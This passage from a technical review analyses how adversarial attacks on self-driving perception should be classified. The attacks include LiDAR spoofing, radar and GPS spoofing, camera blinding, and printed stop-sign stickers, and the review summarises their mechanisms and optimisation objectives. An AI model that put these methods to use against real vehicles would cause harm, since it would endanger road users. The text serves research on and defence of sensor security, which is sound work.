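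Under the same size limit, the best per-frame attack is at least as strong as any universal attack, which uses one perturbation for every frame, because a per-frame attacker could use that same perturbation throughout. Published comparisons can still show the universal attack doing better. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that turn camera images directly into steering and speed commands. On one model, a perturbation shared by all the frames of a video pushed the steering off by more than 3.5° in 96.3% of frames. Two methods that computed a new perturbation for each frame did so in 86.2% and 4.0% of frames under the same size limit. The gap has more to do with how thoroughly each method searched than with whether the perturbation was shared, and the weakest method takes only one gradient step.

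### Many views of one object

A physical object never looks exactly the same to a camera twice. Expectation over transformation (EoT) deals with this by averaging over views. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the problem

$$\max_v \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(g_v(x)))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(g_v(x)),\, t(x))\big] < \epsilon.$$

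Here $t$ is a transformation, such as a rotation or a change in lighting, and $T$ is the range of transformations the attacker draws from. $P$ is the probability the model assigns to $y^*$, the wrong answer the attacker has chosen, and $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original in the same view. At each step, the attacker draws several random views, calculates the gradient for each, and uses the average gradient to change the object's surface.

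Athalye and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images and found that the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer in 96.4% of random views on average. For 200 rendered three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%, with wide variation between objects. They also printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59. In their survey, Modas and colleagues cite this work for a fall in classification accuracy from 68.8% to 1.1%, but those figures come from the rendered objects.

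None of this makes the attack data-agnostic. In the EoT objective, the average runs over views $t$ while the object $x$ stays the same. The 1,000 images each had their own perturbation, and the turtle's pattern was computed for that turtle. Athalye and colleagues draw the distinction themselves. They say that universal perturbations solve "a different problem", and in preliminary experiments they found that such perturbations don't automatically survive changes of view. An attacker who wants both properties has to average over objects and views together:

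$$\max_v \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{X}}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f_m(t(g_v(x))),\, y)\big].$$

A doctored sign that misleads a classifier from every angle may still be specific to that sign. The attack is class-universal only if the same pattern works on other signs of its class. This is a small step for stop signs, which are built to look alike. Modas and colleagues point out that people vary far more, so a pattern that hides any person is a much stronger result than one that works on any stop sign. Both count as class-universal, so it helps to name the class next to the label.

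An attack made with Expectation over Transformation (EoT) isn't guaranteed to work from views outside the range chosen for it, and Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation. They rendered objects at any rotation, but the farthest camera position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. A car approaching a sign covers a much wider range of distances.

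### Other inputs and other models

The word "transfer" is ambiguous here because people use it for both images and models. In terms of the objectives above, universality is about whether a perturbation still works when $x$ changes and $f_m$ stays the same, while transferability is about whether it still works when $f_m$ changes. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) observes that a universal perturbation is related to the target model rather than to the image. Such a perturbation could work on every image and still fail on another network.

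The survey claims that universal perturbations transfer well and that physical attacks transfer poorly. Both claims can be true if the first means only that such perturbations *can* transfer. The evidence for them comes from different kinds of experiment. The first claim relies on the 2016 tests on stored images, which counted any change of label as a success. A physical attack faces harder conditions and often has to produce one particular error, such as a missed stop sign.

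Even under the easier conditions of 2016, the results depended heavily on which network was used to compute the perturbation and which was attacked. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 changed 73.5% of labels on the similar VGG-16 but 53.6% on GoogLeNet. One computed on GoogLeNet changed only 39.2% on VGG-16.

One class-universal attack in the survey was tested on a second detector, both indoors and outdoors. Indoors, its success rate in hiding stop signs was 85.6% on the original detector and 85.9% on the second. Outdoors, the rates were 72.5% and 40.2%. The attack was class-universal in both settings, so universality alone can't explain how well it transferred to the second detector.

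A perturbation that has to work on thousands of images may still be more likely to work on other networks. It can't rely on the oddities of one image, so it has to exploit something more general, which other networks trained on the same data may also have learned. Testing this would require comparing universal and data-specific perturbations on the same pairs of models. The cross-network results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cover only universal ones.

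Attackers can aim for transferability by averaging over several models. The survey describes a patch computed on five models together, with an average success rate of about 95% on those same five models. That rate doesn't show how well the patch would work on a sixth. When classifying an attack, it is safest to record data dependence from tests on new inputs and transferability from tests on new models, without inferring either from the other.

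### What "data" means for an echo or a position

The data-dependence axis suits cameras because images vary widely, and a change that misleads a model on one image may not mislead it on another. Jamming an ultrasonic sensor, however, drowns out any echo, so the attacker does not need to optimise over inputs. In the notation of the definition, $g_v(x)$ barely depends on $x$. Modas and colleagues correctly label such attacks data-agnostic, but the label is not very informative, since any attack that replaces the input will work regardless of what the input was.

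Even then, the attack doesn't succeed on every input. If a jammed sensor always reports a clear path, its output is wrong only when something is in the way, so jamming it in an empty car park doesn't change its output. The formal definition requires the output to change, so the perturbation is adversarial only for some inputs.

Adaptive spoofing is harder to classify. Modas and colleagues describe an ultrasonic device that listens to the sensor's signals, cancels the real echoes and sends false ones adjusted to the moment. They label this data-agnostic too. The method does work on any input, but each signal the device emits fits the echoes present at the time and would probably fail if replayed later. Similarly, gradient methods can attack any image, but they compute a new perturbation for each one, so the perturbations are data-specific. The survey's definition concerns the perturbation,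 which makes adaptive spoofing closer to data-specific.

The survey's text describes GPS attacks as data-agnostic, but its table places a GPS replay attack outside the data-agnostic column and gives no reason. Perhaps this is because the attacker retransmits particular recorded signals, but the definition concerns the victim's input, not the attacker's recordings. The receiver could have been picking up any genuine signals when the attack began, so the replay attack seems to belong with the other GPS attack in the table.

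For sensors like these, the data-dependence label is less useful than a record of whether the attack replaces the signal and whether the attacker has to follow the current signal to do so. The label becomes useful again when a learned model interprets the data. False LiDAR points that a detector takes for a vehicle on an open road might not have the same effect among the real points of a crowded street, and only tests in several scenes can determine whether they do.

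### Settling the label

*UniAda* is a good test case because it calls its perturbation universal and image-agnostic, and states that the distribution is the set of images from one driving scene. The experiments used 14 videos of 15 to 66 frames each. For each video, *UniAda* summed the loss over all the frames, computed one perturbation and measured its success on those same frames.

The 96.3% success rate is good evidence that one perturbation can disturb a model throughout a clip, which matters because an error in a single frame may do little harm. But frames from such a short clip mostly share the same road, light and traffic, so the rate is not evidence that the perturbation would work on another street. In the survey's terms, the fairest entry is "data-specific (one driving scene), shared across its frames".

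Labels in summary tables also need checking. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (Ravi Kumar, 2021) correctly explains that the DeepFool method computes a perturbation for a single image and that universal perturbations work on any image with high probability. However, its table swaps the two labels, with "Universal" one row too high, apparently through a copying error. Someone who relied on the table alone would misclassify both methods.

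These questions settle most cases:

- **What counts as one input?** It may be a frame, an object, a scene or a whole drive. For a physical attack, count objects or scenes, because one object produces many frames.
- **Which inputs went into the computation?** A single input suggests a data-specific attack, a sample from one class suggests a class-universal one, and a sample from many classes suggests a data-agnostic one. An attack that involves no such computation has to be judged by its tests.
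- **Did the perturbation stay the same from one input to the next?** If the attacker had to recompute or adjust it each time, it is data-specific, however general the method.
- **Did the researchers test it on held-out inputs, meaning inputs that played no part in the computation?** New photographs of the same sign test only whether the perturbation survives a change of view. Evidence for a wider label has to come from other signs, other people or other roads.
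- **Did it work on each class?** In the linear example, a shift that flips every input of one class and none of the other would score 80% on a test set with 80% of its inputs from the first class. That average would make a class-universal perturbation look data-agnostic.

When the way an attack was computed and its test results support different labels, the label should follow the test results. A pattern computed for one stop sign is class-universal if it also works unchanged on twenty other stop signs of different sizes and ages. If a pattern was computed on thousands of images but tested only on those images, nobody has checked whether it is data-agnostic, and the entry should record it as "data-agnostic, not tested on held-out inputs".

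## Classifying attacks that send signals into a sensor

An attacker with a loudspeaker, a radio transmitter or a laser can make a sensor take a false measurement without altering anything in the scene. Modas and colleagues call such attacks device attacks and label nearly all of them data-agnostic. They use all three knowledge labels for them, although most of the attacks don't involve a learned model and the attacker mostly needs to know about the sensor hardware.

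### Ultrasonic sensors and radar

An ultrasonic sensor sends out a ping and treats the first echo as coming from the nearest obstacle. A jammer emits a continuous tone near the sensor's own frequency, which masks real echoes and makes the sensor report a clear path. A spoofer sends a false echo, which must arrive after the sensor finishes transmitting and before the first real echo, which would otherwise set the measurement. Yan, Xu and Liu (2016) tried both attacks in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*. Abrar and Hariri (2023) report in *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that the target was a Tesla Model S.

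The survey labels both attacks black-box, but spoofing requires knowing the timing of the pings as well as the sensor's frequency. An attacker could learn both by listening near a car while it parks, so the label is defensible if "black-box" means that no inside information is needed. A more useful entry would be "model: not applicable; hardware: frequency and ping timing, measured from outside".

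Changing the sensor can make that knowledge insufficient. Ordinary ultrasonic sensors always send the same ping, so they accept a well-timed imitation as an echo. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2018) proposed varying the ping and checking that each echo matches it. An attacker who knows the whole design still doesn't know the next ping, and has to copy it before the real echo returns. Jamming can still work, because a sensor may recognise the noise as false but be unable to pick out the real echo.

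Radar spoofing takes more knowledge than ultrasonic spoofing. If a radar sweeps its frequency upwards at a rate $S$ and the echo differs from the outgoing wave by $f_b$, a stationary object is at a distance of

$$d = \frac{c f_b}{2S},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A jammer only has to transmit in the right frequency band. A spoofer who wants a false object at a chosen distance has to produce the right $f_b$, which takes knowledge of the sweep's rate and timing. Yan and colleagues varied the slope of their false sweep, and the false object's distance changed periodically as a result.

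Modas and colleagues classify this work inconsistently. They first describe the radar and ultrasonic attacks together as black-box, then call the radar attacks grey-box. Their table uses only the grey-box label, and it lists only the hiding of objects, although the text also describes false objects. The grey-box label fits the spoofing better than the jamming.

The attacker measured the radar's frequency from outside, and with good enough equipment could also infer the slope and timing of the sweep. Such an attacker would start with no information about that particular radar and know most of its waveform by the time of the attack. The attack is black-box if classified by the attacker's initial knowledge, but grey-box if classified by what they knew when they transmitted. Both are worth recording because they lead to different defences. Keeping the datasheet secret would stop an attacker who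 depends on it, but not one who measures the waveform. If the radar changed its sweep unpredictably, old measurements would become useless, and the attacker would have to repeat them faster than the sweep changed.

### Satellite navigation

The survey covers two 2008 papers on global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues developed a portable spoofer for civilian GPS in *Assessing the Spoofing Threat*. Papadimitratos and Jovanovic studied replay attacks in *Protection and Fundamental Vulnerability of GNSS*.

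Modas and colleagues describe a counterfeiting attack in which the attacker first jams the receiver until it loses the satellites, then sends it stronger signals in the same format. If the receiver locks on to them, it calculates whatever position they imply. In a replay attack, the delay before retransmission shifts the position and time the receiver calculates. The replay results come only from simulations, as the survey's table correctly shows.

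These attacks are labelled white-box because the signal specification is public. Simple counterfeiting is also labelled data-agnostic because, once the receiver has locked on to the false signals, the position it computes depends on them alone. That second label doesn't hold for receivers that use one countermeasure in the survey, which predicts the next position, time or Doppler shift from past values and discards any solution that differs too much from the prediction. To get past it, an attacker would have to know roughly where the car is and how it is moving, start with false values close to the true ones, and move away from them slowly. The false signals would then have to fit one particular journey, so this countermeasure changes the data-dependence label as well as the knowledge label.

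Other countermeasures detect physical traces of the attack. A receiver can search for the weaker genuine signal underneath the false one, or compare the signals at two antennas to check whether they arrive from many directions, as real satellite signals do, or from a single transmitter. More knowledge of the signal format would not help the attacker much against these checks. The attacker would need to cancel the genuine signal or imitate several directions at once, and the 2020 scheme has no label for that kind of capability.

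### Cameras

A camera adjusts its exposure as the light changes. If an attacker shines a strong enough light into the lens, the adjustment reaches its limit and part or all of the image turns white. In a second attack, which Modas and colleagues call auto control confusion, the attacker switches the light on and off. The camera needs a few seconds to settle after each change, so repeated bursts keep it from settling.

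Petit, Stottelaar and Feiri (2015) tested both blinding a camera and confusing its exposure control in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. The survey marks this camera study as grey-box and the one by Yan and colleagues as black-box. For both attacks, the attacker must at least know which light the camera admits. Yan and colleagues found that an infrared LED had no effect on the camera, while a laser beam blinded it. Confusing the exposure control also requires a rough idea of how long the camera takes to settle, so the grey-box label has slightly more support for that attack.

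Both attacks are data-agnostic, although the effect of blinding depends on the surrounding light, so the same lamp may white out the image of a street at night and do much less at noon. Abrar and Hariri repeated the laser technique on the depth camera of a small robotic car to impair its braking at obstacles. This is evidence that the technique works on another kind of camera, but a test vehicle with a depth camera differs greatly from a production car.

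### False points in a LiDAR

In the relay attack by Petit and colleagues, an attacker at distance $a$ receives the victim's pulse, waits for a time $\delta$ and sends it back. The false echo arrives after $2a/c + \delta$, so the LiDAR calculates

$$d' = \frac{c}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{c} + \delta\right) = a + \frac{c\delta}{2}.$$

The delay can't be negative, so the false point is never closer to the sensor than the attacker is, and a false point behind the attacker's own car poses little threat.

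Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) got around this limit in *Illusion and Dazzle*. Early LiDARs fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can predict when the next ones will come and time false echoes for them. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes this as the harder variation because the signal has to arrive within a small window. *Illusion and Dazzle* also includes a saturation attack, which floods the receiver with light of the LiDAR's own wavelength. Weak light produces false points at random positions, and strong light blinds part or all of the sensor.

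Modas and colleagues label the 2015 relay attack grey-box and everything in the 2017 paper white-box. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) instead calls an attack white-box if the attacker must synchronise with the LiDAR, which takes advance knowledge of its scanning pattern, and black-box if not. Under this definition, the delayed pulses are white-box, and both relay and saturation are black-box. This division fits the mechanisms better, because a relay attacker only returns light that has just arrived and a saturation attacker needs to know little more than the wavelength. The survey's white-box label for saturation is therefore hard to justify. But the 2023 labels describe only what the attacker knows about the sensor, not about the object detector.

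Synchronised pulses can also hide objects. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that places false echoes closer than the minimum distance at which the LiDAR reports anything. The LiDAR keeps the false echo because it is stronger than the real one, then discards it as too close, so the real object's points are lost. The attacker has to know the sensor's timing and filtering rules, neither of which involves a neural network.

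### Making sixty points count

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, combined a signal attack with an attack on a learned model. They aimed to make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, detect an obstacle just in front of the car.

The attackers first tried false points without optimising them. They replayed the 2017 signal patterns and their own, moved the points to 100 different angles and generated 100 random shapes. Apollo detected no obstacle in any trial. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, the attackers could place about 100 points, only 60 of them reliably, whereas a real car at the same distance produces around 2,000.

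So Cao and colleagues looked for arrangements of the 60 points that would mislead the network. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and describes each cell with eight values, such as the number of points and their average height. For each cell, the network then estimates how likely it is to be part of an obstacle. Cao and colleagues took a set of false points recorded from a real LiDAR and adjusted only three numbers: a rotation $\theta$, a shift in distance $\tau$ and a height scale $s$. They minimised

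$$\sum_{i}\big(1 - p_i\, o_i\big)\, w_i,$$

where $p_i$ and $o_i$ are the two scores that Apollo uses to accept cell $i$ as part of an obstacle, and the weight $w_i$ is largest at the target position. Driving the sum down raises both scores where the attacker wants the obstacle.

An ordinary gradient method did poorly because the loss was noisy at small scales and nearly flat at large ones. The search got stuck when it took small steps and went in the wrong direction when it took large ones. Cao and colleagues therefore started the search from many combinations of rotation and distance, which raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%. The rate reached about 75% with 60 points.

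They also found that so few points could be enough because Apollo grouped them with ordinary reflections from the ground. In one case, 20 false points produced an obstacle containing 283 points. Apollo had flattened the point cloud into a grid, discarding the height information that would have separated the false points from the reflections.

The white-box label is correct because the method needs gradients through the network and knowledge of the processing before and after it. Cao and colleagues assume access to the model and the perception system but don't mention the training data, so "white-box, training data unknown" is more exact. The hardware entry should also include the LiDAR's firing sequence.

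The survey's table also correctly records the attack as tested in a driving setting but not physically. The false points came from indoor laser experiments on a 16-beam LiDAR. Cao and colleagues then digitally added them to 300 frames that a 64-beam LiDAR had recorded on a half-minute drive. The attack is physical, but the test was on-signal, and the 75% is a share of frames.

The attack by Cao and colleagues is not data-agnostic, because they optimised each set of points for a single frame, which Sun and colleagues list among the attack's limitations. The best evidence for a wider label is a test in which Cao and colleagues reused each successful set of points, unchanged, on the next 15 frames. With 60 points, the reused sets worked more than 75% of the time on average.

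The main result is the chance of finding an attack for a given frame, whereas that figure is the chance that an attack already known to work keeps working. Multiplying them gives a little over half, which is roughly the chance that an attack prepared for a random frame works on it and also on one of the frames that follow. The 15 frames cover about 1.5 seconds, so the car is still on the same stretch of road. Cao and colleagues did not claim that the attack could be reused more widely; they wanted to know whether the car had to be in exactly the right position. The entry should read "data-specific (one scene), reusable for about 1.5 seconds".

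Modas and colleagues may have chosen "data-agnostic" because the laser can add points to any scene and the optimisation can run on any frame, but both facts describe the method rather than the finished perturbation.

### Attacks that need no gradients

Sun and colleagues investigated why detectors could mistake 60 points for a car. A real car produces few points when another object partly hides it or when it is far away. Neither applies to a car just in front of the victim with nothing in between. The researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from recorded drives, moved them to just in front of the victim and ran three detectors on the result. All three still detected a car every time, usually with almost the same confidence. Distant cars gave the same result. The detectors had learned to recognize sparse cars without accounting for where a real car could produce so few points.

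An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about the detection model. Sun and colleagues collected 100 sets of points from partly hidden cars and made another 100 from a computer model of a car, then inserted them into about 15,000 recorded point clouds. With more than 60 points, the success rate exceeded 80% on all three detectors. The points that Cao and colleagues optimised did worse in a comparable test. Of 20 sets that fooled Apollo 5.0, none fooled either of the other two detectors.

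This attack is black-box with respect to the model and needs no queries, although the researchers queried the detectors to discover the weakness. The case for calling it data-agnostic is also much stronger, since the same shapes worked across thousands of scenes with only small adjustments to fit the laser beams. Some of the shapes came from the same collection of drives as the test scenes, which might have inflated the result, but the computer-made shapes did about as well. Most of the testing was again digital, with only preliminary trials using a real laser.

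Sato and colleagues, however, classify this attack as white-box because the attacker has to synchronise with the LiDAR. They also list the attacks in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) as white-box, although that paper calls them black-box at the level of the model. The labels conflict only if a table has a single column for attacker knowledge.

| LiDAR attack | Label in the 2020 survey | Label by synchronisation | Knowledge of the detector |
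|---|---|---|---|
| Relay (Petit and colleagues) | Grey-box | Black-box | Not applicable |
| Delayed pulses (Shin and colleagues) | White-box | White-box | Not applicable |
| Saturation (Shin and colleagues) | White-box | Black-box | Not applicable |
| Optimised points (Cao and colleagues) | White-box | White-box | White-box |
| Sparse cars (Sun and colleagues) | Not covered | White-box | Black-box |
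| Points moved out of an object's outline (*Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*) | Not covered | White-box | Black-box |

Better hardware can make knowledge of the detector unnecessary. Sato and colleagues improved the optics and electronics of the spoofing device and injected more than 6,000 points, enough to draw a complete car. An attacker with that device doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the detector, because a detector working correctly would classify those points as a car. The 2019 work required white-box access partly because it had only 60 points to work with.

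*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes a laser attack called PLA-LiDAR. The attacker measures a LiDAR of the same model as the victim's, then injects either a recorded point cloud or one optimised against a detector. Only the optimised point cloud requires access to a detector. The spare LiDAR stands in for the victim's hardware as a surrogate model stands in for the victim's detector, so the knowledge entry should mention it.

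### LiDARs that are harder to predict

In that part of the measurements by Sato and colleagues, the full-car attack worked on only one of the seven LiDARs, the Velodyne VLP-16, which nearly all earlier researchers had used. Another early model fires two lasers at once, so each false pulse creates a pair of points and the attacker can't draw a chosen shape. Each of the five newer models has one of two features that manufacturers added to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another.

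The first is timing randomisation, in which the LiDAR varies the interval between its pulses. An attacker who knows the complete design may still not know the next interval. A timing error of $\Delta t$ moves a false point by $c\,\Delta t/2$, so an error of ten nanoseconds shifts it by about 1.5 metres. Sato and colleagues measured the randomness in five LiDARs and calculated its effect on five detectors trained on the same data. Randomisation reduced the success rate of injecting a false car from 80% to 100% of test cases to averages of between 16% and 34%.

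That protection depends heavily on the detector's training data. For a detector with the same design but different training data, the attack's success rate stayed at 100% at every level of randomisation. This detector identified a car from as few as ten scattered points. A countermeasure in the sensor can therefore fail even if it removes the attacker's knowledge of the timing, because the detector did not need the points to be in the right place.

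The second feature is pulse fingerprinting. The LiDAR that Sato and colleagues tested sends its pulses in pairs and seems to accept only echoes with the right gap between them. About 100 random false points still got through. In their calculations, fingerprinting reduced the success of injecting a fake car by only 3% on average but reduced the success of hiding a real one by 63%. This is because 100 points are enough to suggest a car, while hiding one requires displacing most of its points.

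For randomised LiDARs, Sato and colleagues found an attack that needs no synchronisation. The attacker fires pulses faster than the LiDAR does, so every measurement in the affected area picks up a false echo at a random time, and scattered points replace the real objects. In an outdoor test, a detector failed to detect five real vehicles for more than ten seconds. Sato and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't need to know the scanning pattern, but it still takes some knowledge of the hardware. One LiDAR with an unusual wavelength lost only 28 points because the attackers' laser didn't match it.

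Each defence has changed what the next attacker has to know. Randomisation stopped attackers from exploiting the firing sequence, so they flooded the sensor instead, which doesn't require knowing the sequence. Fingerprinting then blocked most of the flood, and later attackers got round it by using partial knowledge of the scan timing, which makes their attacks grey-box. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which describes a LiDAR chip built to resist such attacks, notes that adaptive versions remain effective against timing fingerprints. Its threat model assumes that the attacker may know the structure of the defence but can't predict the random values the LiDAR generates for each shot. "White-box" should likewise mean that the attacker knows the design but not the random values in advance.

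Attacks on localisation, where the car works out its position by matching LiDAR scans, face the same obstacle. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) analysed weaknesses in scan matching to decide where to place false points, and produced position errors wider than a typical lane in three common algorithms. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports strong effects regardless of the shape of the surroundings, which would make the attack less dependent on scene data. It still assumes knowledge of the sensor's scanning pattern, though, and its effect may be limited on LiDARs with randomised timing or pulse signatures.

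Two other recent papers describe attacks at the edge of this category. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) uses electromagnetic interference instead of light. This is still a physical attack, but the relevant hardware knowledge concerns the LiDAR's circuits. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) uses an external modulated signal to activate malicious software already inside the LiDAR. Installing that software requires earlier access to the sensor. Modas and colleagues would probably exclude this attack as a cybersecurity matter. An entry for it should record the installation and the trigger separately.

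### Why device attacks are usually data-agnostic

These attacks act on the measurement, before any software has interpreted the scene. In the relay formula above, the false distance $d'$ depends on where the attacker is and how long they wait, not on the true distance to the object. If the LiDAR accepts the false echo, the result is the same whether the real echo came from a lorry or a wall.

When a detector interprets the false points, nearby real points can strengthen or weaken their effect, as the ground reflections did in Apollo. Sun and colleagues had good evidence that their false points worked in many scenes, whereas Cao and colleagues' evidence covered a second and a half.

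A quick way to check any device attack is to ask whether a false sensor reading is enough to achieve its goal. If the detector must also produce a particular output, calling the attack "data-agnostic" requires testing the same signal in different scenes.

### When the attack destroys the signal

No useful value of the distortion limit $\epsilon$ can cover attacks that destroy the signal, such as blinding a camera. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and distance is the largest change in any pixel. At night, some pixels are close to 0, and a blinded camera outputs 1 everywhere, so the distance is almost 1, which is the maximum. An $\epsilon$ large enough to admit the attack would therefore admit every other image too. Requiring the signal to be legitimate doesn't help either, because a camera can output an all-white image.

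How much distortion flooding a LiDAR causes can depend on the stage of processing at which it is measured. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the point cloud as completely randomised, but proposes reconstructing it from the full waveform, the record of light that the LiDAR received before reducing it to points. If that works, the attack destroyed the information in the point cloud but not in the raw signal. A counterfeit GPS signal, by contrast, closely resembles a genuine one, but the calculated position may be far from the truth.

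Cao and colleagues avoided the difficulty by limiting what the attacker can do instead of how much the signal changes. Their constraint is a set $\mathcal{A}$ of false point patterns that the spoofing device can produce. Applied to device attacks in general, the definition becomes

$$f_m(g_v(x)) \neq f_m(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \in \mathcal{A}.$$

This approach covers blinding, jamming and false points, and it requires researchers to state what their device can do. The set of signals it can send must come from measurements, because the number of false points a device could inject grew from 60 to more than 6,000 within a few years.

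The choice of limit also affects defences. Adversarial training, which adds attack examples to a model's training data, usually defines those examples with a distance limit. Sun and colleagues point out that their attack fits no such limit, so they trained two detectors on a sample of their false cars instead. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% against one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% against the other, and both became considerably worse at detecting partly hidden real cars.

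The classification should still have a separate entry for how much of the signal an attack destroys, because this affects whether the car can detect the attack. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* says that jamming and blinding are typically detectable from abrupt changes in point density. The paper on reconstruction says that the false points from flooding are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud. Both may be right if false points look ordinary individually but are noticeable when thousands appear at once.

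## Classifying attacks that use objects and printed patches

When an attacker uses a sticker, a printed poster or an oddly shaped box, the camera or LiDAR still works as designed and accurately measures what is there. The attack succeeds only if the software misinterprets the measurement. Almost every attack of this kind therefore depends on a learned model, so the labels for attacker knowledge and data dependence are more informative here than they are for jammers and lasers.

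### Signs altered one at a time

In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) attacked a sign-recognition system they had built. The system finds circular signs in an image and passes each one to a neural network, which classifies it as one of 43 types of German traffic sign. The researchers altered real traffic signs, company logos and blank discs. For each picture, they picked an incorrect sign type and used EoT to compute a pattern that would make the network output that type under random changes in perspective, brightness and size.

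The survey correctly labels this attack data-specific, because each computation starts from a single picture. Seven logos with 20 wrong answers each therefore required 140 computations.

The logo attack works because the network assigns a sign type to every input. For clean logos, its classifications had low confidence and changed with the viewing angle, so a system could learn to ignore them. Altered logos were classified as the attacker's chosen sign type in 85.7% of cases, compared with 54.3% for altered traffic signs. Adversarial training cut these rates to 11.4% for logos and 2.5% for signs. The logos may have kept more of their effect because the training examples were altered traffic signs.

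The survey labels the work white-box, but Sitawarin and colleagues also tested their patterns on a second network and called that test black-box. On stored images, the success rates against the second network were only 14.3% for logos and 7.1% for traffic signs. In tests from a moving car, altered traffic signs succeeded in 96.7% of frames against the second network and 92.8% against the first. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the first network's is an average over two printed signs and the second's is for the better sign alone. The researchers had also printed only signs that did well in simulation. The road result is good evidence that a carefully chosen sign can transfer, but the stored-image rates are a better guide to how often an untested sign would succeed.

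Both networks were trained on the same dataset, and Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to assuming access to the training data. So the attack on the second network is grey-box under the survey's definitions.

*DARTS* also describes a method that uses no gradients. A lenticular print has a ribbed surface that shows different pictures from different angles, so a driver and a camera at a different height can see different signs. In indoor photographs, the network correctly identified whichever sign was visible from the camera's position. Sitawarin and colleagues call this attack black-box, but "not applicable" is a better entry for knowledge of the model, because the network makes no mistake. The attacker needs to know the heights of the camera and the driver's eyes, which counts as knowledge of the vehicle.

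### Stickers for any stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, introduced a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. In the notation used so far, it solves

$$\min_v \; \lambda\|M \cdot v\|_p + \mathrm{NPS}(M \cdot v) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X^V}\big[L(f_m(x + T_x(M \cdot v)),\, y^*)\big].$$

The mask $M$ confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, for example in the shape of graffiti. The first term keeps the pattern small, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. NPS penalizes colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is an average over $X^V$, a set of images of the sign at different distances and angles and in different lighting. $T_x$ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in each image. The attacker minimizes $L$ because it measures the distance from the wrong answer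 $y^*$ here.

Some of the images in $X^V$ are real photographs and others are synthetic variations. Eykholt and colleagues argue that purely synthetic views, such as those Athalye and colleagues used, can miss physical effects.

The survey calls this attack class-universal for stop signs. That is plausible, but the reported tests used a real stop sign and a poster of a stop sign. A more exact label would be "class-universal (stop signs), not tested across many signs".

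Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers. A subtly altered poster made the first classifier output "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph taken from 15 fixed positions. Stickers resembling abstract art also succeeded in every photograph, and stickers resembling graffiti succeeded in 66.7%. In frames sampled from a moving car, the poster succeeded 100% of the time and the abstract stickers 84.8%. Stickers computed for the second classifier succeeded from 80% of the fixed positions and in 87.5% of frames from the car.

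A frame counted as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer and had correctly classified a clean sign. This rate differs from the loss of accuracy because it excludes frames where the classifier gave a different wrong answer. Modas and colleagues report that the altered sign reduced the accuracy of both classifiers to zero. That fits the result for the poster on the first classifier, but the original paper describes only stickers for the second, and that classifier still recognised the stop sign from two of the fixed positions.

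All these rates depend on the researchers having cropped each image by hand so that the sign always filled it in the same way, which a car can't rely on. With random crops, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer in 70% of cases on the first classifier and 60% on the second, and any wrong answer in 90% and 100%, respectively.

### From classifiers to detectors

A car first uses a detector to find the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that signs made with RP2 did not fool two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Its explanation is that a detector places its own box around the sign imprecisely, so a pattern has to work under every resulting shift and change of scale.

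Eykholt and most of the same researchers then adapted the method. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, added changes in the sign's position and size to the computation and replaced the loss. Their target, YOLO v2, divides an image into 361 cells and proposes 5 boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. The sign disappears only if no box reaches the detection threshold for "stop sign". The attacker therefore minimises

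$$\max_{s,b} P(s, b, \text{stop sign}),$$

the highest stop-sign probability in any box $b$ of any cell $s$. Lowering the average would not be enough, because one confident box would still reveal the sign.

Stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 85% of indoor video frames and 63.5% of outdoor ones. A poster covering the sign was about as successful indoors against a second detector, Faster R-CNN (85.9%), as against YOLO v2, but its outdoor success rate fell from 72.5% on YOLO v2 to 40.2% on Faster R-CNN.

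From the indoor test alone, the attack would appear to work just as well on another model. The results don't show which difference between the two settings caused the discrepancy, so a transfer rate should always be reported with its setting. It should also be reported with the form of the attack, because the 40.2% applies to the poster, while a later study of commercial cars gives the original transfer rate for the stickers as 18.9%.

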